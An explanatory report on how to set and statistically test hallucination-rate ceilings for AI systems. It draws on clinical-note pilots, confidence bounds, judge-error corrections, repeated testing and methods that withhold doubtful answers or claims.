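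Experiment 11 had only three hallucinations, but it still would not meet a 2 percent ceiling. The errors affected between one and three of its 25 notes, or 4 to 12 percent. In a set this small, even one faulty note is twice the limit. The researchers also refined their prompts on the same consultations they used to measure progress, so the best versions may do worse on new patients.

### A hospital pilot with a rate of 2 percent

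Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a later ten-week hospital trial of MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafted the summaries doctors write when a patient leaves. Eleven physicians could use, edit or ignore the drafts. In their feedback on 100 summaries, they reported hallucinations in 2 percent, inaccuracies in 20 percent and omissions in 25 percent.

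These are output-level rates, so they are closer than the 1.47 percent of sentences to what a ceiling on notes would limit. Whether the tool meets a 2 percent ceiling depends on whether inaccuracies count as hallucinations. If an inaccuracy is a statement that the patient's record contradicts, it is also an unsupported claim, and the rate is between 20 and 22 percent. Two suppliers could therefore give a hospital the same 100 summaries and report rates of 2 percent and 20 percent.

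The feedback came from physicians doing their normal work, who may have missed errors that a dedicated reviewer would find. A true rate of about 6 percent could also produce two cases in 100. But most of the errors seem to have been harmless. The physicians judged that 88 of the unedited summaries had no potential for harm and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford reports that 21 had potential for mild harm, which would bring the total to 110. The correct number is probably 11, because epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) also reports 88 percent and 1 percent for the other two groups, which leaves 11 percent.

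The summary with potential for moderate harm contained the most serious error in the pilot, but the error was an omission and would not have counted toward a hallucination ceiling. The summary correctly stated that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the nine-day treatment was complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent an unrelated problem. Clinicians disagreed about whether the error was serious, and independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk.

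### Starting from an acceptable amount of harm

One way to justify a ceiling is to decide how many harmful errors are acceptable and work backward. In a hypothetical example, a hospital group produces 10,000 AI-written notes a day, and its system exactly meets a 2 percent ceiling.

| Step | Notes per day |
|---|---|
| All notes | 10,000 |
| At least one unsupported claim (2 percent) | 200 |
| A serious unsupported claim (a tenth of those) | 20 |
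| Serious claim still there after review (reviewers catch 80 percent) | 4 |

Four serious errors a day come to about 1,460 a year. In general, if N is the number of notes, r the hallucination rate, s the serious share and c the share that reviewers catch, the number of serious errors left is

N × r × s × (1 − c)

If the hospital group accepts at most A such errors a day, the ceiling is

r = A / (N × s × (1 − c))

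The result depends heavily on the two shares that don't come from a benchmark. The table below shows the same hospital group under different assumptions. The 44 percent in the last row is the share of hallucinated sentences that Asgari and colleagues found to be major.

| Serious share | Caught by reviewers | Serious errors left per day at 2 percent | Ceiling that leaves one per day |
|---|---|---|---|
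| 10% | 95% | 1 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 80% | 4 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 10 | 0.2% |
| 44% | 80% | 18 | 0.1% |

A 2 percent ceiling is therefore right for a group that accepts one serious uncorrected error a day, if a tenth of errors are serious and reviewers catch 95 percent of the serious ones. If reviewers catch only half of them, the ceiling has to be 0.2 percent.

Setting the tolerance as a daily total allows a smaller clinic a higher risk per note. Under the assumptions in the hypothetical, a clinic with 100 notes a day would have one serious uncorrected error every 25 days, so a tolerance of one a day would permit a ceiling of 50 percent. Its patients would then face a hundred times the risk of patients in the large group. Fixing the risk per note is fairer. Four errors in 10,000 notes is 1 in 2,500, and the hospital can decide whether that is tolerable regardless of its size. The daily total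 is still useful for planning, such as estimating how many incidents the safety team will have to investigate.

The calculation also treats every serious error as equally harmful. Many will do no harm because another clinician or the patient catches them, while a few could be fatal. A hospital could replace the share of errors that are serious with an estimate of expected harm, but that would require incident data, which doesn't yet exist for a new system.

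### Comparing with the people replaced

A second justification is that a system should make no more errors than the people or software whose work it takes over. Pieces used this argument in August 2023, when it compared its severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1 percent with studies that found serious factual errors in as many as 10 percent of patient records. The comparison is weak because a patient record is much longer than a 100-word summary, which leaves many more places for an error, and because the studies did not use the company's definition of severe.

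Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which notes written by people had an average of one error and four omissions. If those errors were spread at random, about 63 percent of the human notes contained at least one, so a ceiling set at the human level would be some thirty times higher than 2 percent. Experiment 11, with 0.12 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note, would easily meet the human-level ceiling but fail the 2 percent one, even though it is more accurate than a person by this comparison.

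A strict ceiling can leave patients with worse notes if it leads a hospital to refuse a tool that makes fewer mistakes than its doctors. But error counts from two studies with different reviewers and different consultations do not provide a fair comparison between the tool and the doctors.

Asgari and colleagues also had members of their clinical team write notes from transcripts, and reviewers checked these in the same way as the model's. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. Clinicians don't usually write notes from transcripts, though. A doctor who has examined the patient may know relevant facts that nobody said aloud, and a check against the transcript would count those as hallucinations.

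Software and doctors can fail differently even when their error rates are equal. Doctors' errors vary with their individual habits, while a fault in one model can appear in every hospital that uses it. A doctor who wrote a note may also remember the patient and correct the note later. The most useful comparison would be between the notes doctors sign with the tool and those they sign without it. This would account for both the errors doctors remove from the drafts and any they overlook because the draft looks finished.

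A buyer can use human performance as a minimum requirement, but matching it may not be enough. If doctors' notes already cause avoidable harm, a hospital may reasonably expect a new system to do better.

### Relying on reviewers

The ceiling can also depend on how many errors reviewers are able to remove. If a hospital accepts an unsupported claim in 0.4 percent of final notes and reviewers catch 80 percent, the drafts can have a rate of

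0.4% / (1 − 0.8) = 2%

This reasoning gives a 2 percent ceiling, but the 80 percent is an assumption, and reviewers probably catch some kinds of error more often than others. Tortus' *Hardening The Shell* gives an example of an error that is easy to miss. A patient says that they take paracetamol "when needed", and the note records 500 mg twice daily. The added detail makes the note look more careful, and another doctor might adjust the treatment because of it.

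One physician in the Stanford pilot found the drafts especially helpful for patients with long, complicated stays whom she had met shortly before they left. Doctors have the least independent knowledge of these patients, so an invented detail would be hardest to recognize from memory in the drafts that help most.

Checking everything against the record would remove much of the benefit. According to Stanford's time logs, the tool saved at most three minutes per summary, though the physicians believed it saved more than ten. Three minutes of checking would cancel that saving. A hospital might still want the tool because the physicians reported less burnout, but it could not justify the tool by the time saved.

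Reviewers may also become less attentive when errors are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 drafts contain an unsupported claim and reviewers catch 80 percent of them, leaving 40. If a better model halves the number to 100 but reviewers now catch only half, 50 remain, so the final notes are worse even though the drafts have improved. A hospital can check for this by adding a few known errors to drafts, with safeguards to remove them before anyone treats a patient, and measuring how many of them reviewers find at different error rates.

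The review rate is therefore better used as one term in the harm calculation than as a separate reason for a ceiling. It shows how much worse a draft may be than a final note, but a ceiling also depends on how good the final note has to be.

### One ceiling or several

These calculations become misleading if two systems with the same hallucination rate make errors of different severity. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no property for this reason. In his example, a consultation summary that wrongly says the patient was vomiting could lead to inappropriate care, while one that wrongly says the patient's wife was vomiting probably won't matter.

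Consider two hypothetical systems, each tested on 10,000 notes.

| | Notes with any unsupported claim | Notes with a serious one |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 200 (2.0%) | 5 (0.05%) |
| System B | 150 (1.5%) | 60 (0.6%) |

Both A and B meet a 2 percent ceiling. B has the lower overall rate but makes twelve times as many serious errors. If the hospital adds a second ceiling of 0.1 percent for serious unsupported claims, only A passes. The 2 percent ceiling is still useful because frequent small errors take time to correct and may make doctors distrust the notes.

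Setting separate ceilings requires severity classes that reviewers can apply consistently, and developers define these classes differently. Abridge, another company that produces AI clinical notes, rates unsupported claims as major, moderate or minimal. It rates the degree of support separately, from direct support through reasonable and questionable inference to contradiction. This separation is useful because a questionable inference about a drug can be more dangerous than a flat contradiction about the patient's wife.

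Asgari and colleagues use two scales, and "major" means something different on each. On the first, a major error is one that could change diagnosis or treatment. On the second, which rates possible harm, a major consequence is the death or permanent disability of one patient, or severe injury to several. A buyer who bans "major errors" in a contract without naming the scale could end up with a far stricter or looser requirement than intended.

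A test for a more serious class of error needs more notes, because serious errors are rarer and their ceiling is lower. Pieces faced an extreme case of this problem. A ceiling of 0.1 percent is more practical, because testing it takes about 3,000 notes with no serious error. Hospitals have little experience in choosing such limits. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analyzed the risks to patients.

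A supplier also gains from classifying doubtful cases as minor. The contract should define each class with examples, and people who do not work for the supplier should apply the definitions. They should rate severity without knowing how close the system is to the ceiling. Omissions need a separate limit, because otherwise the supplier can reduce hallucinations by leaving out more of what the patient said.

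### Numerical limits in practice

According to the law firms' descriptions, the Texas agreement requires Pieces to be able to substantiate the rates it advertises but sets no maximum, so it gives others no limit to copy.

Asgari and colleagues attach percentages to their risk scale, which combines the likelihood of an error with its possible harm. They adapted the scale from protocols for medical devices but chose the percentages themselves. Their lowest likelihood class, "very low", covers errors that occur less than 1 percent of the time. They equate this with 0.5 errors in 25 notes, which is 2 percent. The discrepancy doesn't matter in a test of 25 notes, because only a result of zero would fall below either number, but it would matter in a larger test. The "very low" class is also not a ceiling in itself, since the acceptable likelihood depends on the harm.

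Pieces, by contrast, said in August 2023 that its contracts guaranteed its low hallucination rate, which it gave as less than 0.1 percent for severe hallucinations. The guarantee was part of SafeRead, the company's own program, which also did the auditing, according to the company's November announcement. That announcement promised only "very low rates" by contract, without a number.

In the hypothetical hospital group, a tenth of faulty notes are seriously wrong, so a 2 percent ceiling on all hallucinations allows serious errors in 0.2 percent of notes. If "severe" and "serious" mean the same thing, that is twice the 0.1 percent limit on severe hallucinations that Pieces guaranteed in August, and 200 times the advertised rate of 1 in 100,000. Under the August guarantee, two serious errors a day would then remain after review instead of four.

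## Testing a 2 percent ceiling

A buyer who has settled on a 2 percent ceiling still has to decide how many outputs to test and how many failures to allow. If the rule is to accept any system that fails on fewer than 2 percent of the tested outputs, a system with a true failure rate well above 2 percent can pass by luck. A stricter rule accepts a system only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is below 2 percent. This takes at least 149 outputs, and about 1,000 to give good systems a fair chance of passing. The test is harder to get right when the judge makes mistakes, questions are related, or attempts are repeated.

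In an invented example, an insurance company wants to buy an assistant that answers its staff's questions about policies. The policy documents are the evidence base, and an output fails if it contains any claim they do not support. The insurer follows a fixed recipe to write adversarial questions, such as ones about recently changed exclusions or cover that no policy offers.

### The observed rate and the upper bound

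A perfect score can be weak evidence of a low hallucination rate. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked language models for his own biography and marked the errors himself. Thirteen models made none, which he took as evidence that "zero-hallucination is achievable". But each model wrote only one biography. A model that hallucinated in 95 percent of its biographies would still produce a clean one 5 percent of the time, so one clean biography does not rule out a rate that high.

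The upper confidence bound is the true failure rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would occur only 5 percent of the time. If n outputs contain no failures, the bound p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

| Outputs tested, none failing | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 149 | 1.99% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The two rules can also disagree when there are failures. Suppose the insurer tests 1,000 outputs and 19 fail. The observed rate is 1.9 percent, but the upper bound is about 2.8 percent, so the system passes the first rule and fails the second. The first rule is even worse in a smaller test. A system with a true rate of 3 percent has a 19 percent chance of passing a test of 100 outputs by failing on at most 1.

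### How many outputs the test needs

To find the sample size, the insurer assumes that the true rate is exactly 2 percent and calculates the chance of seeing at most c failures in n independent outputs:

P(at most c failures) = Σ C(n, i) × 0.02^i × 0.98^(n − i), for i from 0 to c

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs from n. The test is large enough once this probability is at most 5 percent. With no failures allowed, the sum is 0.98^n, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3, or 149 outputs. With one failure allowed, the probability is 5.03 percent at 235 outputs and 4.94 percent at 236, so the test needs 236 outputs. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

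| Outputs | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true 2% | At a true 1% | At a true 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 4.9% | 22% | 47% |
| 236 | 1 | 4.9% | 32% | 67% |
| 313 | 2 | 5.0% | 39% | 79% |
| 386 | 3 | 5.0% | 46% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 3.8% | 79% | over 99% |

All five tests are about equally likely to reject a system with a 2 percent hallucination rate, but they differ widely in how often they pass a better system. A system with a 1 percent rate passes the 149-output test less than a quarter of the time. It passes 79 percent of the time with 1,000 outputs, and 90 percent of the time with about 1,275 outputs and 17 permitted failures.

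A small test is bad for the buyer too. Even at a 95 percent confidence level, far fewer than 95 percent of the systems that pass may meet the ceiling. Suppose 100 systems are on the market, 10 with a true rate of 1 percent and 90 with a true rate of 2.5 percent. On the 149-output test, about two good systems and two bad ones pass, so nearly half of the accepted systems exceed the ceiling. On the 1,000-output test, about eight good systems pass, and only about 3 percent of the accepted systems exceed the ceiling.

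The insurer therefore chooses 1,000 questions with at most 12 failures, and writes both numbers down before it sees any results.

### When the judge makes mistakes

These figures assume a perfect count of failures. Suppose the insurer uses a model to judge outputs, and it flags 90 percent of the bad ones and passes 95 percent of the sound ones. If the true failure rate is 2 percent, the measured rate would be 6.7 percent.

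*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relationship. Let r be the true hallucination rate, s the share of bad outputs that the judge catches and f the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags. Then

reported rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for failure rates:

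r = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) gives back the true 2 percent.

The correction removes the judge's bias but makes the estimate less certain, because the insurer has to estimate s and f from outputs that people have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that accounts for the uncertainty in both the test and the labels. They wrote it for accuracy. For a hallucination rate it becomes

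variance of r = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/a + r² × s(1 − s)/b] / (s − f)²

where q is the reported rate, n the number of outputs judged, a the number of sound outputs that people labeled and b the number of bad ones.

Suppose the judge flags 58 of the insurer's 1,000 outputs, and the insurer measured the judge's error rates on 500 sound outputs and 100 bad ones. The corrected rate is 0.94 percent, with a standard error of 1.43 percentage points. The upper bound is therefore about 3.3 percent, above the 2 percent ceiling, so the system fails. If people had read all 1,000 outputs and found nine or ten bad ones, the system would have passed.

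Nearly two thirds of that variance comes from uncertainty about f, which running more test questions through the judge does not reduce. Even with an unlimited number of judged outputs, the insurer would need about 1,750 labeled sound outputs to lower the bound to 2 percent for a system estimated at 1 percent. Having people read the 1,000 test outputs would be less work.

Lee and colleagues suggest a way to divide a labeling budget between sound and bad outputs. The tester labels a small pilot set, perhaps ten of each, and uses the results to decide how many more of each to label. For the insurer's judge and a true rate of 2 percent, the formula gives about 36 sound outputs for every bad one, because nearly all the outputs are sound.

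### Where the correction breaks down

With too few human labels, the correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether models recommended items that were in a given catalog. For the film catalog MovieLens, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In the same study, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which partly cancelled out and shifted the measured rate by only 4 percentage points. That shift is small when rates are around 50 percent, but it is twice the insurer's 2 percent ceiling.

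Correcting for a judge's errors can also make the estimate less accurate. Suppose a much better judge wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of sound outputs and still catches 90 percent of bad ones. At a true rate of 2 percent, it flags about 2.3 percent of outputs on average. Over 1,000 test outputs, the uncorrected rate would typically be off by about 0.6 percentage points. A rate corrected using 100 labeled sound outputs and 100 labeled bad ones would typically be off by about 0.9 points, because 100 sound outputs are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent.

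*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when a tester reuses one set of labels for several systems. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a different mix of outputs if the judge's error rates stay the same, but those rates often change. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by the difference s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 when the answers came from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when they came from Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison, shared labels produced a confident result that ranked the two models in the wrong order.

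Fiedler's judges were marking difficult exam questions, and a judge that compares an answer with a policy document should do better. But when the ceiling is 2 percent, even a small change in the judge's error rates can distort the result. Suppose the insurer's judge wrongly flags 5 percent of sound outputs from the supplier's old system but only 4 percent from the new one, perhaps because the new one writes more plainly. At a true rate of 2 percent, the judge reports 5.7 percent for the new system. If the insurer corrects this using the old 5 percent, its estimate falls to 0.8 percent. The insurer therefore needs people to label outputs from the system it is testing, without seeing the judge's verdict first.

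Another method, PPI++, takes the rate that people find in a labeled sample and adjusts it by how the judge's verdicts on the full test differ from its verdicts on the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was poor. But it can add only a little information about rare failures. With the insurer's judge and a true rate of 2 percent, an unlimited number of automatic verdicts would add about as much precision as labeling 29 percent more outputs by hand.

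### Having people read what the judge flags

The judge is more useful for deciding which outputs people should read. If people read every flagged output and discard the false alarms, f drops out of the calculation, and only the share of bad outputs that the judge misses remains uncertain. Pieces Technologies described a procedure like this for its hospital summaries.

If the judge is known to catch 90 percent of bad outputs, a system with a hallucination rate of exactly 2 percent will average 18 confirmed failures per 1,000 outputs, and the limit drops from 12 to 10. A system at 1 percent then passes 71 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent if people read every output. With the judge, people read about 60 outputs instead of 1,000.

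The insurer needs to test the catch rate separately, which it can do by inserting known errors into sound answers. If the judge finds 90 of 100, its true catch rate could be as low as about 84 percent, and the limit drops to nine. The chance of passing for a system with a 1 percent hallucination rate then falls to 59 percent. The calculation is rough because it combines two confidence bounds, and inserted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

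The insurer's staff read the 58 flagged outputs and confirm eight failures. Adjusted for a catch rate of 84 percent, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.7 percent, which is below the 2 percent ceiling. The system failed on the corrected rate, but it now passes on the same 1,000 outputs.

### Conversations and related outputs

The sample sizes also assume that one failure says nothing about the next. In a conversation, an assistant that misreads a policy in its first answer may well repeat the mistake in its second and third. Statisticians measure this dependence by a correlation ρ between failures in the same group of outputs. With groups of k outputs, the effective number of outputs is

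effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If the insurer tests 200 conversations of three turns each and the correlation is 0.3, its 600 outputs carry as much information as 600 / 1.6 = 375 independent ones. A test with 600 independent outputs could allow six failures (1 percent), but a test with 375 could allow only two (about 0.5 percent). To match the 1,000-question test, the insurer would need 1,600 outputs from about 530 conversations.

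A correlation of 0.3 is strong when the failure rate is 2 percent, because if one answer fails, another answer in the same conversation has a 31 percent chance of failing too. The insurer can estimate the correlation from a pilot, but a small pilot would contain too few failures to give a reliable figure. The cautious choice is to assume complete dependence and count 200 conversations as 200 outputs.

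Fiedler handles dependence with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test results and records how much the estimate varies. The tester would preserve the dependence by drawing whole conversations rather than single answers. But the method doesn't work when a test has no failures, because every new sample also has none and the estimated uncertainty is zero.

Questions outside conversations can also be dependent. Fifty questions about the same exclusion clause may all fail for one reason, such as a badly scanned page. Grouping the questions by clause would then be more accurate than treating them as independent.

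### Why one run is not enough

A system can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. In a study reported in HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT whether more than 700 scientific claims were true, asking each question ten times. In several cases it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. A test that asked each question once would have marked these right or wrong depending on the attempt.

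In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Cloud (2026) built a benchmark to measure this inconsistency. They gave 18 models 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The tasks come in families of four close variants. In November 2026, the top five models got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right, an error rate of about 2 to 4 percent. When they had to be right consistently across a family, their average fell to 85.8 percent, and the best model reached 92.4 percent. All five scored 100 percent when one success in four was enough, so they could do the tasks, but not every time.

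Visual tasks accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so most of the test is not about hallucination. The set is also adversarial, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The percentages therefore don't apply to an insurer's assistant, but the difference between the two ways of scoring does. If a system fails on 2 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, it will fail at least once in four attempts on 7.8 percent of questions.

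The figure that matters depends on how people use the system. The single-attempt rate applies when an employee asks an unusual question once. If hundreds of employees ask the same question about flood cover, some may get a wrong answer even though the test recorded a right one. For common questions like this, the insurer might require all of, say, 20 attempts to be right.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact tested consistency over a longer period for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and annotated the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to the Turkish news outlet TRT Haber. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. The women's team had won the European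 Championship in both years.

Gemini made a more elaborate error on 4 August, when it gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. It had taken the total up to 1 August and subtracted the arrivals in July, but not those on 1 August. Most of the chatbots' answers to this question were correct, so a test on another day could easily have missed the mistake.

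Full Fact found mixed results, with reliable answers to many of the questions. Answers in its daily test can vary for several reasons, including randomness, an update by the developer, different search results, or a change in the facts. DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, weeks after Andy Burnham had taken over. Asking the same question ten times in an hour would show the effect of randomness, while asking it daily shows what a regular user would experience. An insurer would want both kinds of test, especially if the supplier can update the assistant without notice.

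Repeated runs can't replace a wide range of questions, however. Seventy daily answers to each of 22 questions make 1,540 outputs per chatbot. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, those outputs provide only as much information as about 71 independent ones. When good questions are hard to write, running each one a few times is still worthwhile. With the same correlation, asking 300 questions four times each provides as much information as about 630 independent outputs, roughly twice as much as asking each question once.

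### Second attempts

A supplier whose system fails will usually ask for another test. This can be a fair request, since a system with a true rate of 1 percent fails the 1,000-output test about a fifth of the time. But each attempt also gives a bad system another chance. If a system at exactly 2 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing one test, its chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests is

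1 − 0.95^10 = 40 percent

The same arithmetic applies if the insurer tests ten suppliers whose systems all have a 2 percent hallucination rate. The chance that at least one passes is 40 percent, and the insurer will buy a system that passed.

Extending a test is a less obvious form of retesting. Suppose a supplier has one failure in the 149-output test, which allows none, and asks to continue to 236 outputs, where one is allowed. If it fails again, it continues to 313 outputs and then 386. Each stage is a valid test by itself, but a system with a hallucination rate of exactly 2 percent has about an 11 percent chance of passing at one of the four stages. The insurer can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance or by using a sequential test, which sets stricter limits at each stage to account for the repeated checks.

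If the insurer wants to allow a second attempt, it can divide the 5 percent risk among the attempts agreed in advance. With no failures allowed, the required number of outputs per attempt rises as follows.

| Attempts allowed | Risk per attempt | Outputs needed, none failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 149 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 183 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 203 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 263 |

Each attempt at the test needs new questions. Suppose a system fails on 40 of 1,000 questions, and the supplier corrects 35 of those answers one by one. The failure rate on those 1,000 questions falls from 4 percent to 0.5 percent, but it could still be close to 4 percent on new questions written the same way. The insurer can write several thousand questions at the start and draw a random set for each attempt. It can also tell the supplier what kinds of errors it found without revealing the questions.

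Benchmark builders take similar precautions. Kelly and colleagues released only about 20 percent of their prompts. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, describes a private test set for checking whether models have overfit the public questions. Adding new questions also keeps a test from becoming outdated. In *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

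For an acceptance test, though, the insurer needs new questions of the same difficulty, so it should write them using the original method and not select questions that systems get wrong. It should also record every attempt, including those the supplier abandoned, and repeat the test after each major update.

### From the test score to everyday use

When a system passes, the upper bound applies only to questions like those in the test. If the test questions are harder than the ones staff normally ask, the rate in everyday use is probably lower, but the insurer has to check this. A system that does well on altered exclusions and invented cover might still fail on ordinary questions for another reason, such as a missing document.

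A system that fails the adversarial test may still meet the ceiling in everyday use. Suppose a rival assistant fails on 200 of the insurer's 1,000 adversarial questions, which is 20 percent, or ten times the ceiling. The insurer's records show that 5 percent of real questions are of this hard kind. On the other 95 percent, the rival fails 0.5 percent of the time. The overall rate is

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 1.5 percent

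To reweight a score in this way, the insurer needs a rule that sorts real questions into hard and ordinary without looking at the system's answers. For example, the rule could count a question as hard if it asks about an exclusion that changed in the past year. If the rule instead counted the questions that the system gets wrong, the failure rate on hard questions would be 100 percent by definition. For the same reason, a tester can reweight a score from a test set filtered against a model only if they know what share of real questions would have passed the filter.

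The result is also sensitive to the share of hard questions. If they make up 7.7 percent of the total, the rival's overall rate reaches 2 percent, and at 10 percent it is about 2.5 percent. A new product or a flood could easily raise the share that much, because staff would ask more about the hardest clauses.

The ordinary questions have a large effect on the uncertainty because there are so many of them. If the insurer tests 600 and the system fails three, the upper bound for this group is about 1.3 percent. The overall rate could then be as high as 2.2 percent, even if the 20 percent rate on hard questions were exact. With five failures in 1,000 ordinary questions, the overall bound would be just under 2 percent. An adversarial test of any size therefore can't establish on its own that a system meets a ceiling in everyday use.

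### One overall ceiling or one for each group

An overall ceiling makes sense when errors do similar harm wherever they occur and no group of people gets most of them. If the insurer mainly wants to limit the time its staff spend correcting answers, an overall ceiling is suitable because 15 faulty answers per 1,000 take about as long to correct whichever questions they come from.

The ceiling should apply to each group of questions, or stratum, when an average would hide a serious problem. If one in five answers about unusual policies is wrong, the rival's overall rate of 1.5 percent understates the risk for customers who hold them. Separate ceilings are also needed when errors in one group do more harm, as with drug doses in a medical assistant, when the mix of questions may change, or when users can choose their questions to exploit a weakness. A customer who learned that the assistant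 invents cover for water damage could ask about it on purpose, and the 5 percent share in past records would no longer be a reliable guide to how often such questions come up.

Testing each stratum separately requires more outputs, at least 5 × 149 = 745 for five strata. With 149 outputs per stratum, a system with a true rate of 1 percent in every stratum would pass all five tests only about once in 1,800 tries. With 1,000 outputs per stratum, it would pass all five 31 percent of the time. The buyer is still as well protected, because a system at 2 percent or more in any one stratum has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that stratum's test.

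A buyer who can't do this could set a 2 percent ceiling overall and a looser one, such as 5 percent, for each stratum. A 5 percent ceiling requires only 59 outputs without a failure, though a system that fails 1 percent of the time would have only a 55 percent chance of passing each test. The insurer could reasonably keep the 2 percent ceiling for questions about whether a claim is covered, where a wrong answer could cost a customer a payout, and use the looser one for questions about office procedures.

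## Meeting a ceiling by withholding claims

A system that exceeds a 2 percent ceiling can sometimes meet it by answering less. Selective classification withholds whole answers when the system's confidence is low, while conformal factuality removes individual claims from an answer. Both methods use labeled examples to set a cut-off, with a mathematical guarantee on the error rate. The guarantee covers only prompts like the labeled examples, so a cut-off that works on ordinary questions can fail badly on an adversarial set. A stricter cut-off can lower the error rate, but it may remove most of the text.

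### Withholding whole answers

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) studies image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. The paper's classifier gives its answer if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise outputs "don't know". Its coverage is the share of images it answers, and its error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong.

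To find the threshold, they take labeled images that the classifier was not trained on and sort them by its confidence. They try a threshold, count the errors above it and calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate, as a buyer would in an acceptance test. If the bound is below the target, they lower the threshold so that the classifier answers on more images; otherwise, they raise it. They divide the permitted risk of a wrong bound equally among the thresholds they try, as with repeated attempts at the test.

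The best-known result is for ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. Geifman and El-Yaniv report that they can guarantee a top-5 error rate of 2 percent, with 99.9 percent probability, while answering almost 60 percent of the images. A top-5 answer counts as right if the correct label is among the classifier's five best guesses. The table shows their results for a 2 percent target on separate test images.

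| Task | Classifier | Images answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | VGG-16 | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet, five guesses | ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet, five guesses | VGG-16 | 53.5% | 1.8% |
| ImageNet, one guess | ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | VGG-16 | 21.3% | 1.9% |

These results confirm the coverage and the 2 percent error rate, but the 99.9 percent confidence is doubtful. The threshold came from about 25,000 images, of which ResNet-50 answered about 14,850 and got roughly 269 wrong. A classifier with a true error rate of exactly 2 percent would make so few errors about 5 percent of the time, so the counts support a confidence of about 95 percent. The published formula, which accounts for 15 thresholds, gives an upper bound of about 2.3 percent on the error rate. Interpolating between the published results suggests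 that guaranteeing 2 percent with 99.9 percent confidence would have meant answering about 54 percent of the images.

The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leads to more refusals. On ImageNet with one guess, the simple measure that Geifman and El-Yaniv chose gave an error rate of 10 percent at 60 percent coverage. An alternative, which measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off, gave an error rate of more than 20 percent at the same coverage.

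The method suits short answers that are either right or wrong. A long answer may have 19 sound claims and one doubtful one, and withholding the whole answer would discard the 19 sound ones.

### Removing individual claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that removes only the doubtful claims from an answer. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. It then writes five more answers to the same prompt and scores each claim by how many of them support or contradict it. The method drops the claims with low scores, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a new text.

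The threshold comes from n calibration prompts whose claims people have labeled. For output i, let rᵢ be the highest score of any unsupported claim. Keeping only claims that score above rᵢ would remove every unsupported claim from that output. If the output has none, rᵢ is lower than any possible score. The threshold is then the k-th smallest of these values, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

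and α is the highest acceptable error rate.

The proof relies on the new prompt being exchangeable with the calibration prompts, meaning that it could equally well have been any one of them. Its r is therefore equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It ranks k-th or lower with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, the threshold removes every unsupported claim from the new output.

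The guarantee therefore limits the output-level rate, which is the chance that an output still contains at least one unsupported claim. With α at 0.02, at most 2 percent of outputs contain an unsupported claim, however many claims each output has.

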